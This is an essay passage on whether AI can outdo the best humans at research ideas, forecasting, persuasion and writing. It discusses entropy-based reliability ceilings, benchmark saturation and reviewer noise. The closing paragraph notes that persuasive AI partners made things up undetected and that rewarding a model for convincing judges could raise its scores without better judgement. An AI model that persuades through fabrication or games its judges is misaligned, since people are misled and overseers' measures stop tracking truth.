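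An earlier experiment did compare AI ideas with human ones directly. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or a language model. Before the projects began, reviewers who didn't know the source had rated the AI ideas higher. After the projects were complete, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. In both studies, AI proposals looked good at first and their weaknesses appeared once experiments began, which is when research taste matters most.

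### Whether the best humans are already near the limit

Sayash Kapoor, one of the leaders of the research experiment, had earlier given a general reason to expect that AI could improve only a little on trained humans in some skills. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that chess is a poor model for most human work. A chess position contains everything a player needs, so better calculation keeps improving play. An election's outcome, however, depends partly on chance and on facts that nobody has. If trained forecasters already use the available information nearly as well as possible, a more intelligent system can do only slightly better. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

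In the formula for the Brier score, this claim means that experts have almost eliminated the second term, leaving only chance. But the first term also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the public evidence gives an event a 70 percent chance, but someone who has read a thousand local news reports can tell that the chance is really 90 percent. The best possible expected score falls from 0.21 to 0.09. A system that reads far more than any person could therefore lower a limit that looks fixed to human experts, as long as the extra information is available to it.

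The forecasting results so far are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which allows AI to equal trained people. They do contradict the expectation that superforecasters would stay clearly ahead. If AI systems keep improving elsewhere but remain level with superforecasters for several years, that would support the prediction. A clear AI lead in the new ForecastBench round, especially on questions without a market price, would count against it. A critic's essay, *AI is not normal technology*, treats Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, but that conclusion is premature for forecasting.

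The persuasion results are a more serious problem for the argument. If elite debaters had been near the limit of what a text conversation can do, AI could not have beaten them by more than they beat random online workers. But the experiments didn't test the exact prediction, because agreeing with a policy isn't acting against one's own interests, and for most people neither is giving a few pence of a bonus to charity. Part of the argument may also still be right. AI beat the debaters by sending more, and the tie at human speed suggests that trained people may be close to the limit of what anyone can do with a few short messages.

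### Plateaus in writing and other judged work

A theoretical paper makes a similar argument about text. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for each task, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ is the desired answer, the ceiling is

$$R^* = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the prompt and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Sixteen equally likely answers have 4 bits of entropy. If the prompt narrows them to four, 2 bits remain and the ceiling is 0.5. No amount of training can raise it, because the missing information isn't in the prompt.

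Users can sometimes supply missing information, as when a programmer clarifies a vague request or a doctor orders another test. Majumdar argues that in creative writing some of that information doesn't exist, because readers want different things and no further detail would make one story correct. He therefore expects performance to level off near perfection in mathematics and well below it in writing.

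Benchmark scores seem consistent with this. Majumdar used the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, which is high when the best models' scores are close together. He applied it to their data on code, mathematics and question answering, and added seven writing benchmarks. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Six of the seven writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most of the seven had top scores well below the maximum.

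But the index makes that result almost inevitable, because its formula assumes more noise in scores near the middle of the scale than in scores near 100 percent. If the best and fifth-best models score 99 and 94 percent on a benchmark with 500 items, the index is 0.43 (moderate saturation). If they score 80 and 75 percent, also 5 points apart, it is 0.85 (high). With only 100 items, the second pair would give 0.93 (very high). A writing benchmark can therefore look saturated while its best models still differ by a clear margin.

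The ceiling also applies to people. A novelist who sees the same short prompt can't know what a particular reader wants either, so a limit on reliability doesn't show whether AI can write better than the best human. The definition also counts it as a shortfall when a prompt has many good answers. Majumdar avoids this for code by treating all programs that pass the tests as the same answer, but fiction has no agreed test for grouping good answers this way.

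Disagreement among judges can make win rates plateau even when writing keeps improving. Suppose half of all readers recognise the better of two stories and the other half choose at random. A writer, whether an AI or a great human author, can then win at most 75 percent of comparisons, however much they improve. An evaluator could still find out whether AI had passed that author by having readers compare the two directly, but the win rate would no longer show how large the lead was.

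Conference reviewing has a lot of this noise. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. One accepted AI-written paper is therefore weak evidence of skill, particularly if the AI's developer submitted many. But noise is a poor explanation for the agents' failure in the shadow experiment, because both reviewers were confident and the automatic reviewers found many of the same faults.

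Training is a more plausible explanation there. A contest program can be checked in seconds, but a research agent may work for six days before an expert grades the result. If developers trained on groups of eight attempts, as they often do with checkable problems, each research question could cost up to $24,000 in model use before the model learned anything from it. Automatic reviewers might provide cheaper feedback. Kirgis and colleagues think that reviewers that reliably recognise good research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether theirs do, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

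Feedback that is easy to collect can also train the wrong skill. In the persuasion experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up. Rewarding a model for convincing its judges would do little to favour true claims, and the model's scores could rise past the best human's without any improvement in its judgement.
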